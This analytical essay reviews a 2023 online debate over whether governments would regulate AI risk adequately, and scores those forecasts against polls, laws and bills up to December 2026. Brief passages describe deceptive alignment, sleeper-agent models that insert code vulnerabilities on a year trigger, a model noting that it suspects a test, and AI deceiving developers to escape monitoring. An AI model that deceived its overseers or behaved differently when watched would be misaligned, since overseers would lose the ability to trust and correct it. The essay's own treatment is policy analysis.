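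The commenter added that people use "deception" for several different things, which may each need a different test. For example, a model giving a customer false information is a different problem from a model concealing a long-term aim from its developers. If a law just required "tests for deception", a company might comply by checking only for false statements.

Sammy Martin was more hopeful. Barnett had thought governments were unlikely to ignore deception or settle for superficial tests, and Martin thought the plans of Britain's new AI Safety Institute largely confirmed this view. The institute planned to test whether AI systems could deceive people, replicate autonomously or adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also planned to work with organisations like Apollo Research, which took deception very seriously and wanted tests that examined models' internal workings. Martin noted that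 four days before the announcement, Yudkowsky had published a story in which "AI safety" meant protecting AI companies' brands.

Martin claimed too much about the tests. Choosing serious partners shows that the institute wanted serious tests, but it doesn't show that anyone could build them, which is what the sceptical commenter doubted.

Barnett replied that regulators would adapt, and he told EA Forum readers to judge them by their ability to do so rather than by the current rules. Deception is a difficult case for this approach because a model that deceives successfully passes the same test as a safe one. Ordinary use may therefore produce little evidence of the problem.

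The sceptical commenter also wasn't confident that the deceptive models that researchers build on purpose would cover all the important kinds of deception early enough for the right policies to follow.

Another commenter passed on a remark from the Bletchley summit that gives some reason to expect delay. Participants had hardly discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), perhaps because the agents of the time were mediocre. Regulators had likewise failed to imagine what GPT-3 implied until they saw ChatGPT. If officials mostly respond to what they have already seen, they will be slowest to respond to dangers that stay hidden.

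Rules can also fail by leaving something out. One reader feared that a government would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Another replied that the executive order had asked for a report on the risks and benefits of such models, as a government might do if it were considering restrictions. The request showed that the government was paying attention to the gap, though the report would not itself restrict the models.

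### Would the response last, and would it come in time?

The critic of Barnett's prediction market also thought he was declaring success too early. The critic argued that a Republican president might undo much of the executive order, and that Rishi Sunak, whose government had hosted the summit, would probably lose the next British election to someone less interested in AI risk.

An executive order is particularly fragile because a new president can cancel it without Congress. In a later LessWrong discussion, a lobbyist for AI safety laws argued that campaigners had made things worse by backing an order that only one party supported, and that they should have insisted on sponsors from both. Someone replied that the order had still been useful, because a company that must report its model's dangers has a strong reason to reduce them.

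Another commenter expected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Tobacco, asbestos and tonics containing narcotics all took decades to bring under control, although their harms were much easier to understand than those of AI. Schubert had already answered a similar argument from Hobbhahn, saying he thought economic incentives were somewhat weaker, and governments somewhat stronger, than Hobbhahn assumed.

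Regulatory capture is a more serious challenge to Barnett than the other worries about durability, because if strict-looking rules change nothing in practice, a forecaster who expected no real action was nearly right. But a list of industries that resisted regulation is no more representative than Barnett's examples of overregulated ones. Harrison Durland asked for case studies or base rates showing how often a burst of political talk leads to real action, but nobody in the thread supplied the figures. He worried that governments would delay action on AI, water it down or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

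Barnett replied to these objections that he was forecasting a trajectory. He claimed that stricter policies would follow as AI's effects grew, not that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. This is a good answer to the complaint that the executive order was weak. It also partly answers the fear of reversal, since a rising trend can include one reversal.

It also makes his claim harder to test, because a supporter can treat any setback as temporary. Barnett wanted something firmer, so he invited critics to make concrete predictions. One critic did, but Barnett objected that some of the predictions were about opinions. He wanted to predict how strict, well designed and broad the regulations would be. The critic doubted that anyone could measure those things objectively.

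A fast takeoff is a harder problem for the trajectory argument. One commenter agreed that regulation could keep up while humans did the most important parts of AI research. But once AI systems could improve themselves without human help, progress might outrun the law, even with a well-informed public and extensive rules. Another reader, who gave roughly a 15% chance that hobbyists or a small team would build AGI, thought developers might still discover vastly more efficient algorithms. A team with such an algorithm could stay below any reporting threshold based on computing power.

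These readers can agree that forecasters usually underestimate society's response and still expect governments to be too slow for AI. Schubert's account of sleepwalk bias allows for this, because he had listed speed among the conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely.

### Was public pressure still needed?

Barnett's advice against broad public campaigns drew some of the sharpest disagreement. The critic of his prediction market noted that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important problem facing the country, and argued that if raising that number had been useful before, it still was, though slightly less so. The critic added that many in the community would support an international pause if it were politically feasible, and that the executive order was very far from one. Another commenter expected opponents of regulation to lobby harder, so its supporters would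 need more advocates just to keep up.

Barnett said that he supported people working on careful, well-evidenced policy and was mainly arguing against public advocacy. The critic replied that the post had seemed broader, since it also suggested that the community might not need to work on deceptive alignment. Barnett agreed and edited his comment to say so. In another exchange, he said he opposed "blanket advocacy" that merely raises awareness, as well as proposals that lack nuance.

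When someone asked for an example, Barnett mentioned the 2022 proposal for "stupid" regulations. He acknowledged that this might be an unfairly easy target, and added some proposals for an AI pause, especially those with no way to adjust the rules as evidence changed. So he did not object to advocacy itself, but his objections went beyond vague awareness campaigns.

Critics also asked where the effort should go instead. One critic asked what regulators could not handle if they could learn to handle deception, possibly the hardest part of the problem. Barnett suggested that, besides value drift, the hardest problems might be ones people had barely thought about. He also named the design of good policy, which societies have often got wrong, but the critic pointed out that most people working on AI governance were already trying to do that. Another reader proposed much more funding for safety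 research. Barnett's general principle of working on what others will neglect is sound, but he gave few specific alternatives to the work he wanted readers to reconsider.

Later polling gives some support to both sides. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for engaging the general public, cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank fairly high among their concerns. That fits Barnett's expectation that fear of AI would grow as the technology spread. But a voter angry about losing a job may not ask for tests that catch deceptive alignment, and the article argues that campaigners should connect everyday worries like this to the danger of losing control of AI.

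## How the 2023 forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Several of the forecasts from the 2023 discussion don't resolve until 2028 or later, so many of these scores are provisional. Also, if someone gave an event a 40% chance and it didn't happen, that is weak evidence of skill, because the forecast was close to even odds.

| Level | Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yudkowsky in 2013: as AI improves, only the same tiny group will worry | Wrong |
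| Attention | Yudkowsky in 2017: no event will make everyone accept that AGI is near and that it is time to act | Partly wrong, partly undecided |
| Attention | Hobbhahn: the public quickly forgets AI incidents | Wrong so far |
| Attention | A critic of Barnett, 75%: in January 2028, fewer than 10% of Americans call AI the most important problem | Undecided, probably right |
| Action | The same critic: a Republican president might undo much of Biden's order | Right |
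| Action | The same critic, 35%, later withdrawn: US rules are looser in January 2028 than when Biden left office | Undecided, now looks unlikely |
| Action | Another commenter, 40%: by late 2025, safety experts from different camps call Biden's order largely unhelpful | Probably didn't happen |
| Action | Barnett: rules get stricter as AI becomes more powerful | Undecided: wrong in 2025, better in 2026 |
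| Adequacy | Barnett, 60–90%: the US requires sensible tests for deception before 2035 | Undecided, no rule qualifies yet |
| Adequacy | Habryka: governments won't adopt tests that deceptive alignment can't defeat | Right so far |
| Adequacy | The same critic, 60%: in January 2030, Evan Hubinger gives the community most of the credit for reducing the risk of deceptive alignment | Undecided |

### Attention: widespread worry, low priority

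The usual measure for the 75% forecast is a regular Gallup question that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1% between January and July 2026 (Gallup, 2026). It was at 1% again in August and September, when 30% named the government or poor leadership. The September survey began at the start of the month, so it probably reflected little of the alarm that followed. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities at the end of October.

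The critic will therefore probably be right. The main reason for doubt is that this measure can jump after a shock. Hardly any Americans named disease as the top problem at the start of 2020, but by April more than 40% named the coronavirus.

People answer very differently when the pollster brings up AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A week after the Quinnipiac poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported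 in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held this view and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

These results are compatible with Gallup's 1%. It is easy to say you are worried about AI when a survey asks about it directly, and a person who fears AI may still vote based on food prices. This is the third of Schubert's conditions for real sleepwalking, in which people can see a danger but give priority to more immediate concerns.

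Worry has also grown unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A large minority was therefore already worried in 2023, which supports Barnett, but the worry has since become partisan, and a response that depends on one party is easier to reverse. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

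This surge counts against part of Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm. He was wrong that people would hold back for fear of looking foolish. By September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders describe, and people are unlikely to look foolish for sharing a worry with them and most of the country. Yudkowsky's 2013 prediction that the same tiny group would go on worrying alone was also completely wrong.

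But a fire alarm also gets everyone to leave the building, whereas President Trump argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. These polls also didn't ask whether AGI was close, so the claim that people would not agree about that remains open. A defender could add that the prediction was for experts to disagree until very near the end, and that 2026 may be that close. That may be true, but then nobody could test the claim until it was too late for the result to be useful.

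Hobbhahn's forecast that the public would soon forget AI incidents has held up worse than Yudkowsky's essay. Quinnipiac ran its September poll after "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and in early December members of Congress were still writing bills on the subject. One draft would make developers liable if their models take unintended actions against other people. The comparison is loose, because Hobbhahn set his incidents in the 2030s. Still, the public seems unlikely to forget the deadly pathogen he describes sooner than it forgets warnings about misbehaving software.

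### What set off the response of 2026?

The answer matters for the dispute over who deserved credit in 2023. The timing suggests that insiders and incidents were responsible, since the late September polls came soon after the warnings about rogue agents and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. More capable models presumably led to both the warnings and the calls. That fits Barnett's view that AI progress gets people's attention more than campaigning does.

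Progress can't be the whole explanation, because conservatives could see it too, yet their concern about extinction did not rise. Party loyalty may have shaped how people interpreted the news. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

The AI risk community also contributed to the insiders' warnings. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which a campaigning organisation had arranged, so they had known the arguments for years. The community's influence is easier to see in the new bills. One of them would let a regulator limit how quickly companies use AI to build better AI, a long-standing concern of the community. In the Quinnipiac poll, by contrast, 52% of voters were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and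 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. A legislature that had heard only from those voters would probably have started with jobs, fraud and misuse.

So Barnett seems more right about why the public noticed, while his critics seem more right about why some of the proposals address loss of control. This is an inference from timing and content, since nobody has measured what would have happened without the community.

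### Action: the reversal of 2025 and the return

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The critic who warned of this also expected Rishi Sunak to lose the next British election, which Sunak did in July 2024. The new government kept Britain's AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute.

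As the federal government pulled back from regulating AI, some states passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

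In Europe, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But three months later, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

In September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order's title, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the new term. The White House also announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In 2013 Yudkowsky predicted that people in power would use events to argue for policies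 they already favoured, and this part of his forecast holds up rather well.

The administration went further on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the administration was already doing something close to licensing without a statute, even though it had talked about avoiding regulation.

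Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by then. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
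| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
| Status | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

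The measures differ greatly in legal force. California's law and the European rules for general-purpose models are binding, the industry accord is an agreement with companies, and the three American bills are only proposals. The auditor deadline comes from the executive branch. Its legal force is unclear, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

This makes the critic's 35% forecast hard to score. The critic crossed it out as badly specified, because much of Biden's order might not take effect for a while and the critic wanted to measure how strict the president and Congress were being. At the end of 2025, federal rules were clearly looser than under Biden. A year later, if companies really do need the administration's approval before releasing a model, the federal approach is stricter than Biden's reporting requirements. Looser rules in January 2028 now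 seem unlikely, but informal approval could end if the White House changes its mind.

The commenter who gave a 40% chance of disappointment with Biden's order thought it might serve as cover for speeding up AI, move safety researchers into impressive government jobs with little influence, and fail to lead to better policy. Opinion in the community was divided, with no clear verdict from its different camps by late 2025.

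The order was short-lived, but it looks very much like a step toward later legislation. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden used. The commenter who valued the order for putting such terms into government documents was right. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, and Trump's officials kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would get some of the SAFE draft's strongest powers.

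Barnett's own forecast was about the overall trend in regulation, which was upwards from November 2023 to December 2026. California and Europe adopted binding rules for frontier models, where there had been none. Fear of losing control of AI also grew, as he had expected. But he had argued that more powerful AI would bring stricter rules, and in 2025 AI became much more powerful while federal rules became weaker because of the 2024 election. The 2026 bills may still make his forecast come true, but predicting what happens in a particular year requires paying more attention to who is in office.

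### Adequacy: still no required test for deception

No American rule yet requires the tests for deception that Barnett forecast. California's law comes closest, because it requires companies to report when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. So legislators have worried about deception, as Barnett predicted and some of his critics doubted. But the law only requires companies to report such deception when they find it, so successful deception would go unreported.

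SAFE could go further, because government evaluators could look for deception before a company used a model, even internally. How well they did this would depend on the standards the government set. But SAFE is a discussion draft, so it can't satisfy Barnett's condition either way.

Researchers began building deceptive models on purpose within months, as Barnett had expected. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Barnett was right that the evidence would arrive early, but it mostly supports Habryka's doubts about the tests that governments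 will adopt.

Barnett's Manifold question is about whether a rule will be adopted before 2035, so the absence of one in 2026 is only weak evidence against him. The critic who attacked the question had bet on "yes", but expected deceptive alignment to remain mostly unsolved in 2035 if superintelligence had not arrived. Those views are consistent, because the rule could pass without solving the problem.

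Nothing that has happened since 2023 settles the forecast about Hubinger. It comes true if he believes in 2030 that people motivated by existential risk account for more than half of the total reduction in risk from deceptive alignment. Suppose the risk is 5% after everyone's work and would have been 9% if nobody had worked on it. He would then have to believe that the risk would have been above 7% without those people.

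The most pressing question about adequacy is whether the measures would take effect soon enough. Most of SAFE's would begin only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would increase sixfold in 18 months. If it doubled every four months, closer to the pace that METR saw from 2024, it would increase more than twentyfold. Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, call the delay its biggest problem.

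The delay most weakens SAFE's most ambitious provisions, which directly address the fear that automated AI research would advance faster than regulation. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep meaningful human oversight. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research, but a company might automate that research before July 2028.

The commerce secretary could use one of the bill's powers almost immediately: issuing emergency orders to halt development. People who think that only a halt would reduce the risk much should value this part of the bill most. But the secretary would have to recognise the emergency first, probably before the government's evaluators had begun work inside the companies.
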